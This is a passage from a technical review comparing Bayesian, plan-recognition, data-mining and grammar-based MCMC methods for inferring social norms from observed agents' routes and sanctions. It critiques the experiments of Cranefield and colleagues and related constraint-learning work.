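After one trip, the methods had about the same precision, though plan recognition was ahead when agents ignored the norms 60% of the time (80.0, compared with 58.5 for the Bayesian method). From the fifth trip on, the Bayesian method had higher precision and recall, however often agents ignored the norms. It still worked when every agent ignored them, but its recall was about 20 points lower.

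### Why the older methods failed

Cranefield and colleagues say that the older methods reject lawful plans because they infer many more norms than the Bayesian method does. The results support this for plan recognition, which inferred between 25 and 30 norms on average, compared with the Bayesian method's 18. But data mining inferred only 6 to 17, so its problem was that it inferred the wrong norms rather than too many.

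The threshold of 0.5 is enough to explain why plan recognition collapsed. At that threshold, the observer treats a place as forbidden unless two thirds of travellers use it. Neither lawful road on the road map had that many travellers, and few places in a graph of 35 nodes are likely to. After one trip, almost everything off the agent's path looks forbidden, so the observer allows only a few plans. After several trips by different routes, even the places on those paths fall below two thirds. The newcomer then has no plan left, as on the map without norms, and scores 0 on both precision and recall.

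The data-mining method had an average precision of 45.0 with a standard deviation of 49.7, which is what we would expect if it scored either 0 or 100 in every repetition. In 45% of repetitions, every plan that the observer allowed was lawful, and in the other 55% it allowed no lawful plan. Since the average recall over all repetitions was 5.2, the successful observers must have allowed about 12% of the lawful plans on average.

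A few wrong bans can have this effect, as the ban on H shows. Stray punishments, which had nothing to do with norms, probably caused some of them. In the simulation, one step in a hundred drew a stray punishment, while at the lowest violation rate agents ignored the norms on only one trip in a hundred. At these rates, there would be about nine stray punishments on the road map for every real response to a violation. The Bayesian observer allows for stray punishments, but the data-mining observer treats every punishment as evidence of a norm.

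Stray signals can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method did worse as violations became more common, when it should have done better because more of the signals were genuine. As the violation rate rose from 0.01 to 0.6, the number of norms it inferred after 20 trips rose from 8 to 17, and its precision fell from 45 to 0. The likely reason is that seven norms were in force at once, so the shouts were about different violations, and what the trips before them had in common would often be the junctions that many routes pass through. The same thing happens with the two shouts on the road map, where the two punished trips had only H in common before the shouts.

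### How fair the comparison was

Between them, the four researchers had helped design all three methods, so they knew how the older ones were meant to work. But several features of the test favoured the Bayesian observer.

The simulated agent chose its plans by the same procedure that the Bayesian observer assumes. The paper gives only one set of values for the chances that somebody sees a violation, punishes it, or punishes an agent for no good reason. The researchers apparently used these values both to generate the signals and to interpret them, while the data-mining method doesn't use them.

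The paper doesn't specify whether the observer knew the compliance rate when the researchers changed it, which could make a large difference. Suppose everyone ignores the norms and a bystander shouts at a traveller on the bridge. If the observer knows that nobody is trying to comply, this trip multiplies the odds of never(B) by about 98. If it still assumes a compliance rate of 0.99, the trip multiplies them by 0.98 and provides almost no evidence.

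The true norms also came from the Bayesian observer's own language, so its list of candidates always included them. The data-mining method can't express all of them, because it counts only unbroken sequences and so can't directly represent a rule that an agent must never reach one place at any point after another. The tests didn't use the main strength of Oren and Meneguzzi's method, which is identifying norms that apply only during a particular task, because none of the simulated norms were limited in this way.

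Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour, not the wording of the norms. This is reasonable when a method finds an equivalent norm in different words. It is less convincing when a method cannot represent the norm, or can do so only by banning too much.

The researchers also tested Oren and Meneguzzi's method with only one threshold, 0.5. A higher one, which would have singled out the bridge on the ten trips, might have prevented some of the collapse. The test shows that 0.5 is a bad choice for this graph, but not how well the method could do with a better threshold.

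The data-mining results are harder to judge because the paper gives no window size or thresholds for that method. It also doesn't mention the final step, in which the observer asks a neighbour to confirm each candidate. If the researchers left this step out, they tested only half of the method, since the mining was supposed to produce a short list of questions. A list that includes both eating and littering is acceptable if somebody will say which one is forbidden. Leaving the questions out would be defensible, because the answers would have given the data-mining observer information that the others lacked, but the paper should have reported the omission.

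The program seems to have differed from the published procedure in another way. At the lowest rate of violation, the data-mining observer inferred an average of 7.9 norms after a single trip, with a standard deviation of only 2.1. The published procedure infers nothing until it sees a sanction, and most first trips should have contained none, since even a trip through all 35 nodes would draw a sanction less than a third of the time. If most trips yielded no norms, an average of 7.9 would have a far larger standard deviation. Either the program inferred norms without waiting for a sanction, or it had seen more than one trip.

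The Bayesian observer also got to adopt 18 norms when the society had seven, so at least eleven of them were not true norms. The extra norms seem to have done little harm, because the observer still allowed 95.5% of the lawful plans. Many were probably like eventually(M) on the road map, which every plan satisfies. But a newcomer would not know how many norms to adopt, and the researchers did not test adopting only norms with odds above 1.

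The reported number of repetitions, 50, seems to be wrong. An observer infers a whole number of norms each time, so an average over 50 repetitions must be a multiple of 0.02, but the published averages include 10.55 and 17.95. Every average in the comparison is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests 20 repetitions. With 20 repetitions, the difference in precision between the Bayesian method and data mining after 20 trips at the lowest rate (64.8 against 45.0) is less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. The difference in recall (95.5 against 5.2) is far too large to be explained by chance.

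The text also slightly overstates how far the competing methods fell. It says that precision and recall had dropped to 0 for all of them by the 20th trip, but data mining still scored above 0 at the two lowest rates. Even so, newcomers who relied on the older methods as the researchers ran them would have rejected nearly every lawful plan. The test gives much weaker evidence about how those methods would do with better thresholds and somebody to ask.

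### How well the Bayesian observer did

The Bayesian observer's results are less impressive than the comparison suggests. After 20 trips at the lowest rate of violation, about a third of the plans it allowed still broke a true norm. Its precision had hardly changed from 62.6 after the first trip, but its recall had risen from 43.2 to 95.5. The observer mainly learned from the later trips that it had wrongly rejected many lawful plans.

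The paper doesn't report how a newcomer who knew no norms would have scored. It would allow every plan, so its recall would be 100 and its precision would be the share of all plans that are lawful. If that share were 60%, the newcomer would do about as well as the Bayesian observer, but if it were 20%, the observer's 64.8 would be a big improvement. Without this baseline, the results show that the Bayesian method avoids the older methods' mistakes, but not how much it learned about the norms.

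In a longer experiment, the researchers gave the Bayesian observer 100 trips, with and without sanction signals. When agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, precision started at around 55 without signals and around 60 with them. Precision and recall rose quickly over the first ten trips and slowly after that. The signals had a larger effect when agents ignored the norms 30% of the time and there were more violations to punish. In that case, signals raised precision but lowered recall.

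The researchers suggest that stray punishments may explain the lower recall, because they make lawful plans look forbidden. In the road map example, if the first traveller goes via C and somebody shouts at them there for no good reason, the odds of never(C) would be about 0.49, not far behind the 0.75 of never(B). An observer that always adopts a fixed number of top-ranked norms could easily adopt both. More trips via C without shouting would correct the mistake.

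This result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that sanction signals substantially improve recall, a claim also made in the 2015 abstract by Cranefield and colleagues. The abstract reports better results overall. Its observer adopted the top ten norms and reached an F1 score as high as 0.95. When violations were rare, the observer behaved lawfully at least 70% of the time in societies with many norms, and up to 99% of the time in societies with few. In the 2016 paper, the figure is about 60% across a range of violation rates. The abstract doesn't describe its experiments in enough detail to explain the difference.

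The two papers also disagree about whether more norms make the task harder. In 2016, the researchers drew random subsets of the seven norms and scored the observer after 100 trips. Precision and recall rose slightly as the number of norms grew, but the error bars overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusion. The rise may be partly because the observer adopted a fixed number of norms. If it adopted 18 in this experiment too, at least 17 would be surplus in a society with one norm, and at least 11 in a society with seven.

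## What the observer must know about others' goals and preferences

In the 2016 test, the simulated agent's only goal was to reach its destination. Real travellers usually care about other things too, and a newcomer may not know what they are.

An observer can infer norms from people's plans even when they pursue entirely different goals, as long as the observer can work out what each person is trying to do. A harder requirement is that the observer must know which plans people have and how burdensome they find each one.

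### Agents can have different goals

Oren and Meneguzzi allow the observed runs to come from one agent pursuing several goals over time, from several agents with their own goals, or from a mixture. Cranefield and colleagues' observer also gives each trip its own goal, and compares the trip only with other plans for that goal.

Variety in the travellers' goals even helps the observer. Suppose some travellers from H are going to another town, K, which they can reach only through the centre or over the bridge. A trip to K through the centre multiplies the odds of never(B) by 1.99, compared with 1.495 for a trip to M that avoids the bridge. The trip to K is stronger evidence because the ban rules out half the plans for K but only a third of those for M.

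The trip to K is also strong evidence against the false obligation eventually(M). No plan for K visits M, so a traveller who respected that obligation would have given up the journey. The route alone divides the odds of eventually(M) by 100, whereas trips to M could never change them.

### The observer must work out each goal

Cranefield and colleagues assume that the observer can infer where each agent started and where it is going. They expect this to be simple when agents use a plan library in which every plan belongs to a goal, because an observer who recognises the plan also knows the goal.

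An observer who mistakes a lawful detour for a trip to C loses evidence of a real norm, and one who makes the opposite mistake sees evidence of a norm that may not exist. Suppose nine shoppers walk from H to C and stop there. The direct road is the only plan for their goal, so their trips are not evidence about the bridge and should leave the odds of never(B) unchanged. But if the observer saw them set out for C and assumed they were going on to M, each trip would multiply the odds by 1.495, and all nine by about 37.

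### The observer must know the plans and their costs

Oren and Meneguzzi assume that agents have a common plan library and "a shared notion of the natural rewards within the system". Cranefield and colleagues assume that "all agents share the same set of possible plans", and their formula can weight these plans by preference or cost.

To see why costs matter, suppose that no norm forbids the bridge. It is just slow, and nine travellers in a row avoid it. If nothing else influences them, they are a tenth as likely to choose the bridge as to choose either of the other roads, so the bridge has a weight of 0.1 and the other roads have a weight of 1 each. A trip that avoids the bridge multiplies the odds of never(B) by

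$1 + p_{comp}\,\dfrac{W(\text{plans the norm forbids})}{W(\text{plans the norm allows})}$

An observer who wrongly assumes equal weights calculates $1 + 0.99 \times 1/2 = 1.495$ for each trip, and $1.495^9 \approx 37$ for all nine. An observer who knows that the bridge is slow calculates $1 + 0.99 \times 0.1/2 = 1.0495$ for each trip, and $1.0495^9 \approx 1.5$ for all nine.

If both start with odds of 0.5, the observer who assumes equal weights ends up almost 19 to 1 in favour of a prohibition that does not exist. The one who knows about the slow bridge ends up with odds of 0.77 and still thinks there is probably no norm. Nine travellers in a row would avoid a slow bridge 64% of the time even without a prohibition, compared with 2.6% under equal weights.

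The next table shows how the same nine trips count under different weights. In the last row, the bridge is a shortcut, as in the earlier example where the bridge route was 5 long and the others were 8. With a cost sensitivity of 1, this makes the bridge about 20 times as attractive as each of the other roads.

| Weight of the bridge | Travellers who would use it if no norm existed | Factor for one trip that avoids it | Factor for nine trips |
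|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.25 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.50 | 37 |
| 20 | 91% | 10.9 | over 2 billion |

Mistakes about costs can therefore mislead the observer in both directions. An observer who mistakes a slow road for an ordinary one will infer a norm that doesn't exist, and one who mistakes a shortcut for an ordinary road will underrate the evidence for a real norm. When the bridge is a shortcut, one lawful trip gives about as much evidence as six trips on the map with equal roads.

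Knowing the costs also makes it very hard to find norms against things agents would rarely do anyway. If the slow bridge were forbidden, the observer would need about 75 lawful trips to become as confident as it would after nine on the map with equal roads.

A plan that agents do not have is like a plan with a weight of 0. If all the travellers drive lorries too heavy for the bridge, their avoiding it is not evidence of a norm, but a newcomer on foot might not realise this. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that the observer could use public knowledge, such as transport routes and timetables, to learn which plans are available. An observer with no other information may have to assume that the other agents are like itself.

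Although Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everybody knows the costs, their algorithms don't use them. Algorithm 1 treats all alternative plans alike, so after nine trips that avoid the slow bridge, it lists the bridge as prohibited. The counting version also infers a prohibition, with nine pieces of evidence for it and none against. The researchers plan to extend the method to take costs into account.

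They also point out that a rational agent might break a norm when the benefit outweighs the penalty. The compliance rate would then depend on the temptation, and travellers would break the rule more often when the bridge is a shortcut. The 2016 model uses the same rate however tempting the forbidden plan is. Cranefield and colleagues expect that weighting plans by cost would help their observer find norms faster and more accurately, but they leave this for future work.

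### What data mining assumes instead

The data-mining method of Savarimuthu and colleagues doesn't require information about goals, plans or costs. If nine travellers avoid a slow bridge and nobody shouts in disapproval, the method correctly infers no norm.

The method assumes that the observer can recognise a sanction before knowing any of the norms. The observer and the society must therefore agree on what counts as a sanction. This seems reasonable within one culture, but sounding a car horn may be a scolding in one town and a greeting in another. An observer who mistook greetings for sanctions would look for an offence in whatever people were doing when they met a friend.

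The method also attributes some sanctions to the wrong causes. Plan-based methods tend to infer prohibitions on things that people avoid for other reasons, such as the slow bridge. Data mining tends to infer prohibitions on common actions, because these are more likely to come before a sanction by chance.

Suppose 200 people travel from H to M on the map with the slow bridge, and nothing is forbidden. About 95 go through the centre, 95 take the east road and 10 cross the bridge. If one step in a hundred draws a stray shout, the observer hears about six shouts. As in the earlier example, it collects the two events before each shout. H would appear in about four of these collections, C and E in about two each, and B probably in none. The observer would suspect the busy places, even though only about 1% of visits to each one drew a shout.

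### Separating shared rules from private tastes

So far, all the travellers have disliked the slow bridge equally. Suppose instead that half dislike it, giving it a weight of 0.1, and the other half consider it as good as any other road. The observer knows this but can't tell which travellers dislike the bridge.

If nine different people each make one trip and avoid the bridge, the odds of never(B) rise by a factor of about 6.6. If one commuter makes all nine trips, the factor is only about 2.9, because the observer concludes that this person probably dislikes the bridge.

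In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong tested whether people reason about norms and desires in this way. They recruited 200 people in the United States online and gave them two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray instead of returning it. Casey has been watching without Bailey's knowledge and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

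For each story, Tan and Ong randomly divided the participants into five groups. Four groups estimated the inputs to a Bayesian model, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if a norm required it but Bailey did not want to. The fifth group, of about 50 people, judged how likely the norm and the characters' desires were, given what the characters did. The researchers then used the first four groups' estimates to predict the fifth group's judgements.

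They compared three full models with two reduced ones. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgements.

| Model | Assumption | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norms and desires affect actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
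| Desires only | Norms play no part | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | Desires play no part | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The participants changed their minds in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. They thought the norm less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected.

Tan and Ong conclude that people consider both norms and desires. The litter story supports this, but in the tray story the model with only desires did as well as the fully connected model. The researchers prefer the fully connected model, which had the highest average correlation, though only slightly higher than the joint-effect model (0.939 against 0.931). The participants' direct estimates are better support for the fully connected model. Participants thought that a norm would change what people want, and would change what people do even if their desires stayed the same.

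The experiment is a weak test of how newcomers learn norms, because the participants already knew about returning trays and not littering. Many were certain of the norm before they saw anybody act. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in an unfamiliar setting. Each character also had only one choice to make, so the participants did not have to recognise a plan or estimate the cost of the alternatives.

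### What agents assume about one another

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan applied the idea of shared norms to agents that plan over hundreds of steps. Their learner assumes that the other agents pursue their own rewards, mostly comply with a common set of norms, and know those norms for certain. The researchers admit that the last assumption may be false, since the other agents may still be learning too, but it means the learner doesn't have to infer what they believe.

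The learner interprets an action by planning from the other agent's point of view. For each candidate norm, it calculates how much reward each available action would bring the agent if that norm were in force, and it expects agents to favour actions with higher reward. Suppose an agent passes apples in somebody else's territory without taking any. Apples are rewarding, so the agent would probably have taken them if nothing forbade it. The learner therefore considers a norm against taking them more likely.

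The learner can separate norms from desires because it already knows what the others want. Every agent in the simulation gains from eating apples and receives a small penalty for other actions. The learner takes these desires as given and updates only its beliefs about norms.

Even with this knowledge, it accepted many false norms, and the share that were false grew as it watched longer. When five norms were in force, 47% of the norms it had accepted after 75 steps were true, but only 32% were true after 300. When only one norm was in force, 6% were true after 300 steps.

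The learner also had trouble with norms that were hard to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to catch up with the cleaner first and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4. It often concluded that the obligation did not exist, when in fact the farmers were finding it difficult to meet.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced each agent that died with a novice. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the population forgot all of the obligations. Even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. The obligations belonged to particular roles, so a novice often had only one other agent to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also changed which norms they followed, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

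Three learners that started without any established norms came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. When an agent acts on a mistaken belief that a norm exists, it gives the others evidence for that norm. By assuming that everyone shares the same norms, the agents can therefore make that assumption true.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Robotics researchers study a closely related problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as inferring, from demonstrations, the implicit constraints that experts follow. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, a number that scores its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the agent's behaviour. Constraint learning usually takes the reward as known and infers what stopped the expert from getting more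 of it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the intuition that the constraints forbid highly rewarding behaviour that the expert chose to avoid.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers constraints from safe demonstrations and the cost function for each task. The method generates trajectories that would have cost less than the expert's. The expert would have chosen one of these if it were allowed, so each must break a constraint. The method then looks for a forbidden region that every lower-cost trajectory enters and no demonstration does.

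On the map where the bridge is a shortcut, an observer using this reasoning could prove from a single lawful trip that the bridge is forbidden. The Bayesian observer would only multiply the odds that it is forbidden by about 11. The first conclusion is stronger because it assumes that the expert never wastes effort or breaks a rule, though Chou and colleagues show how to modify the method for imperfect demonstrations. If the bridge route were longer than the observer thought, the observer would be just as certain but wrong.

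*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) justifies using a known reward by arguing that a designer can often describe the main task with a simple one. The method then needs to learn only what the agent must not do, such as cross a bridge in one of the paper's examples. This argument makes sense for a robot whose designers chose its task, but a newcomer watching strangers did not choose their goals and may not know what they find rewarding.

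Most recent work still requires the observer to know the reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a known reward, as did *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022). Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume that the learner can observe the rewards but not the constraints.

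Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also take the reward as known in their main method, though they consider an unknown reward in an appendix. However, they drop the requirement that the observer know how actions change the state of the world. Their method learns this from the demonstrations, then generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward and treats them as likely violations. It needs no examples of anybody breaking a constraint. The researchers report that, in simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data.

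Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the reward. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume that the reward is known in advance or that all experts want the same thing. For example, cautious and aggressive drivers have the same speed limits, and some drivers prefer a scenic route to a short one. Their method, MOCI, infers the preferences of each type of expert together with the constraints they all share.

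MOCI alternates between sorting the demonstrations into types, estimating what each type prefers, and adding constraints that make the demonstrations more probable. The demonstrations don't have to be labelled by type, but the researchers must choose the number of types. They tested it on a small grid with ten trajectories from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, neither of whom could enter the water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited.

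MOCI's scoring method helps explain these false alarms. Forbidding a cell that nobody visited removes only routes that nobody took, so the observed routes become more probable or stay equally probable. The extra constraint therefore never lowers the likelihood, and only a threshold for the size of the improvement keeps it out. On the road map, forbidding the bridge would raise the log-likelihood of nine trips that avoid it by about 3.6 if all roads were equally attractive, but by only about 0.4 if the observer knew that the bridge was slow. A threshold of 1 would correctly reject the constraint in the second case, but only because the observer knew about the delay.

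MOCI can forbid only places that nobody has visited, so a single trip over the bridge would permanently rule out the ban, as in Algorithm 1. The water in the test was also impassable, so it is more like the locked kitchen door than a norm. The methods of Chou and colleagues and of Zhang, Chou and Chiu likewise start from demonstrations that break no constraint, so adapting them to norms would require allowing for violations.

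MOCI can learn preferences because it attaches them to types of terrain, such as grass, rather than to individual cells. An observer could similarly learn how much travellers mind slow roads by watching which roads they choose on other journeys. If they happily take slow roads elsewhere, slowness can't explain why they avoid the bridge. But if they avoid it because of the wind, and the observer does not include wind among the features of a road, it will still infer a ban.

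## How plan libraries and lists of candidate norms grow

On the road map, the observer has only three plans to compare. Realistic plan libraries and norm languages are far larger. The number of plans for a goal depends on how many choices an agent makes on the way, while the number of candidate norms depends on how many tasks, places and facts a rule could mention and how long a rule can be.

### Plans multiply with every choice

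An agent who makes $k$ choices in a row, with $b$ options each time, has $b^k$ possible plans. Suppose M is the first stop on a longer journey, with three roads between each town and the next. A journey with two legs has nine plans, one with ten legs has 59,049, and one with twenty has about 3.5 billion.

A task network stores all of these compactly, since twenty legs with three methods each need only 60 methods. But the observer loses this advantage when it compares plans. For every task in the observed plan, Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithms go through "all possible plans" with the same start and goal. The agent in Cranefield and colleagues' 2016 model also generates every plan for its goal, and their formula adds up the weights of the plans that each candidate norm allows. With ten such legs and the 1,932 candidates in their test, the observer would check a plan against a norm about 114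 million times for each trip.

Much of this work is unnecessary, because the 2016 formula depends only on the total weight of all the plans and the total weight of the lawful ones. If a norm bans one road on the first leg of the ten-leg journey, $2 \times 3^9 = 39{,}366$ of the 59,049 plans remain. The ban rules out a third of the plans, so a lawful trip multiplies the norm's odds by 1.495, as on the original map. If the roads never lead back to an earlier place, an observer can also count the plans on an irregular map by working backwards from the destination and recording the number of routes onwards from each place. Neither paper describes such a shortcut.

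The 2021 robot-arm simulation does avoid listing plans. A robot that has to move five blocks, in any order, into any of three zones has $120 \times 243 = 29{,}160$ plans. Cranefield and Dhiman calculate the probability of its behaviour one block at a time, which takes only five small calculations per run. For each block, they count the zones that the norm allows. If it allows two, each has probability 1/2 and the third has probability 0.

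The shortcut slightly changes the assumption about how agents choose. Suppose the only routes to M are two roads from the centre and one from the east road. An agent who picks at random among whole plans goes through the centre two thirds of the time, while one who picks at random at each junction goes that way half the time.

A recogniser can also avoid listing plans by using landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. The landmark recogniser that Gusmão and colleagues compared with language models needs at most one comparison for each combination of a goal, one of its landmarks and an observed action, which comes to about 5,000 for a typical complete run in their tests. Finding all the landmarks can be as hard as planning, but fast approximations exist.

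Landmarks could also help with norms. Agents have no alternative to an action that is a landmark, so a list of landmarks would provide much of the filter that Oren and Meneguzzi want for unavoidable obligations, without requiring a list of plans.

The 2016 test may not have involved many plans. Cranefield and Dhiman, who reran it, describe its graph as "actually a tree", and a tree has only one route between any two places unless the traveller doubles back. If each goal had only one plan, the test doesn't show how well the method works with a large plan library.

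It would also limit what the observer could learn from routes. When a goal has only one plan, a norm rules out either that plan or nothing. A lawful trip then leaves the norm's odds unchanged, and a trip that breaks the norm divides them by 100. Routes could therefore only be evidence against norms, and any evidence for them would have to come from sanction signals. This fits the 2016 results, in which the observer mainly learned that it had rejected lawful plans. Oren and Meneguzzi's method would have had no alternative plans to compare, which may have contributed to its collapse.

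### How many norms the 2013 notation allows

In the notation $X_y\,z$, there are two choices for $X$. With $T$ tasks and $S$ states, there are $T$ choices for $y$ and $T + S$ for $z$, so the notation allows

$2 \times T \times (T + S)$

norms. Oren and Meneguzzi specify that a state must be complete, meaning that it settles every fact about the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states. With 50 tasks, the number of possible norms is

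$2 \times 50 \times (50 + 1{,}048{,}576) = 104{,}862{,}600.$

The counting version of the algorithm keeps a pair of counters for each of these 105 million norms. At four bytes per counter, they take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hold. But each additional fact doubles the number of states, so ten more facts would bring the total to about 860 gigabytes. Fifty tasks is also a modest number, because each combination of a start and a destination is a separate task, and fifty towns give 2,450 journeys. So if a program stores every counter, Cranefield and colleagues are right that the method needs too much memory.

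Oren and Meneguzzi call the initial set of obligations "potentially very large" and suggest storing only the obligations that the observer has ruled out. They say the counters need similar compression. A program could keep counters only for norms that have some evidence for or against them, although the alternative plans may still add a great many states.

Using complete states also divides the evidence among more counters. If one of the facts is whether it is raining, being on the bridge in the rain and being on the bridge in dry weather are different states with separate counters, so seeing travellers avoid the bridge on dry days tells an observer nothing about wet days.

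Norms about single facts would solve both problems. Oren and Meneguzzi's example, the ban on being in London, involves only one fact. With 50 tasks and 20 facts, there would be only $2 \times 50 \times (50 + 20) = 7{,}000$ such norms. But the observer could no longer represent a norm about a combination of facts, such as a ban on using the bridge in the rain.

### The list of 1,932 candidates

The six types of norm in the 2016 method mention either one place or two. On a graph with $N$ places and $E$ edges, where an edge is a direct connection in one direction, there are at most

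- $2N$ norms about a single place (eventually and never),
- $2E$ norms about the next place, since the researchers include only pairs that an edge connects, and
- $2N(N-1)$ norms about reaching one place at some point after another.

A map with $N$ places and $E$ edges has $2N^2 + 2E$ candidate norms. The road map has only three plans, but its five places and six edges give 62. A tree with 35 places and 34 edges has 2,518. Cranefield and Dhiman report that the 2016 test had 1,932, about a quarter fewer, and neither paper explains the difference.

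The 2016 list is short mainly because the graph is small. Doubling the number of places roughly quadruples the list, which is manageable for a map. But each place stands for a state of the world, so a graph built from 20 yes-or-no facts would have over a million places, and the formula would give about 2 trillion norms.

The list also assumes that the observer judges norms one at a time. If it considered every pair, it would have

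$\dfrac{1{,}932 \times 1{,}931}{2} = 1{,}865{,}346$

combinations to test. The simulated society had seven norms, and there are about $2 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose seven from the list. Judging norms jointly would avoid mistakes such as the false obligation to visit the centre, but the observer cannot test every combination.

### What data mining has to count

Data mining, as in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, has no plan library or list of norms, but the number of event sequences that could come before a sanction still grows very quickly. With $e$ kinds of event and a window of $w$ events, there are

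$e + e^2 + \dots + e^w$

possible sequences. For 35 kinds of event, this is 44,135 with a window of three and about 54 million with a window of five.

The observer counts only sequences that occurred, so it never has to list every possible one. A window of $w$ events contains at most $w(w+1)/2$ unbroken sequences, which is six for a window of three and 55 for a window of ten. If the method also counted sequences with gaps, to find rules about events that are far apart, a window of ten could contain up to 1,023.

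The computer can easily count this many sequences. Confirming them is harder, because the observer has to ask a neighbour about each candidate that passes the threshold. The observer also needs a longer window when people are slow to punish, which adds more innocent events to the list.

### Generating norms from a grammar

A finite list limits how complicated a norm can be. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, a norm can contain a chain of conditions of any length. For example, a robot that has put a circle and then a green square in zone 2 might be obliged to put the next block in zone 3 if that block is a blue triangle.

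Each condition about an earlier move specifies a colour, a shape and a zone. There are three colours, three shapes and three zones, and a rule can also allow any colour or any shape, so there are $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$ possible conditions. The last part of the rule, which specifies the next block and where it must go, also has 48 versions. An obligation with $m$ earlier moves therefore has $48^{m+1}$ versions, which is 2,304 for one move, 110,592 for two and about 5.3 million for three. Because $m$ has no limit, no finite list can include every obligation.

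Cranefield and Dhiman describe these norms with a grammar, as Oren and Meneguzzi do for plans. The norm grammar is probabilistic, meaning that each rule has a probability. A program can generate a random norm by starting from the top symbol and replacing symbols using rules chosen according to their probabilities, until no symbols are left to replace.

A norm's prior probability is the probability that the grammar generates it. "No norm" has a prior of 0.5. Longer norms tend to have lower priors because they need more grammar rules, and each additional rule multiplies the prior by a probability below 1. For example, if a grammar added another condition half the time, a norm with four conditions would be at most an eighth as probable as one with a single condition. General terms such as "any colour" are also more probable than specific ones such as "green".

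This prior helps remove useless clauses. Suppose one candidate is an obligation that applies only to blue triangles, and another is the same obligation plus a clause saying that green triangles may go in zone 1. The extra clause changes nothing, because the obligation never restricted green triangles. Both candidates fit the evidence equally well, but the shorter one ends up more probable because it has the higher prior.

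### Searching the grammar at random

The observer then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a huge set of possible norms by a random walk. If the walk runs for long enough, the share of time it spends at each norm approximates that norm's probability given the evidence. Cranefield and Dhiman adapted a version of MCMC that other researchers had developed to write computer programs automatically.

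The norm is stored as a tree, like a parsed sentence. At each step of the walk, the program

1. picks one part of the current norm at random, with equal chances,
2. deletes that part and uses the grammar to generate a random replacement of the same kind, and
3. decides at random whether to move to the new norm or stay with the current one.

The replacement might be a single word, such as a different colour, or the whole norm. Let $\theta$ be the current norm, $\theta^*$ the proposed one and $|\theta|$ the number of parts in a norm. The program moves with probability $r$, or with certainty if $r$ is above 1, where

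$r = \dfrac{|\theta|}{|\theta^*|} \times \dfrac{P(obs \mid \theta^*)}{P(obs \mid \theta)} \times \dfrac{\alpha^{I(\theta^*)}}{\alpha^{I(\theta)}}$

The first fraction corrects for the different numbers of parts the program could have picked. The second fraction compares how well the two norms explain the observations. The prior doesn't appear because it already took effect in the second step, where the grammar proposes short and general norms more often.

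Cranefield and Dhiman added the last fraction. $I(\theta)$ is 1 if the norm is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.1. A norm is irrelevant if it explains the observations no better than "no norm" does. The penalty makes an irrelevant norm ten times less probable than its prior alone would make it. On the road map, eventually(M) is irrelevant because every plan satisfies it.

For example, suppose a grammar generates the road norms, the compliance rate is 0.99, and the observer has seen the nine lawful trips. The current norm is never(E), and the program proposes replacing E with B. Compared with "no norm", never(B) makes the nine trips about 37 times as probable, and never(E) makes them about 13 million times less probable. The program therefore always accepts never(B). It would accept the reverse move with a probability of about one in five billion.

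The relevance test depends on the compliance rate. After the tenth traveller crosses the bridge, never(B) explains the routes only 0.37 times as well as "no norm", so the observer would penalise the true norm as irrelevant. With a compliance rate of 0.9, never(B) explains them 2.8 times as well, and the observer would not penalise it.

### How well the search worked

Cranefield and Dhiman first reran the 2016 test, where the finite list allowed a comparison. When agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, the random search had a precision of 67.8 and a recall of 89.9, compared with 64.8 and 95.5 for the 2016 method. The difference in precision is small beside the standard deviations of 12 to 15 points. When agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, the search did about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. The search has no advantage on this task, since the observer can check all 1,932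 candidates, but the test shows that sampling reduces accuracy only slightly.

The second test used the robot arm and one true norm, which had two parts. If the robot had just put a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, but it could always put square blocks in zone 3. The researchers varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from 0 to 55% of runs in steps of 5 points, with three trials at each level. In each trial, they ran ten random walks of 4,800 steps from very different starting norms and discarded the first half of each walk.

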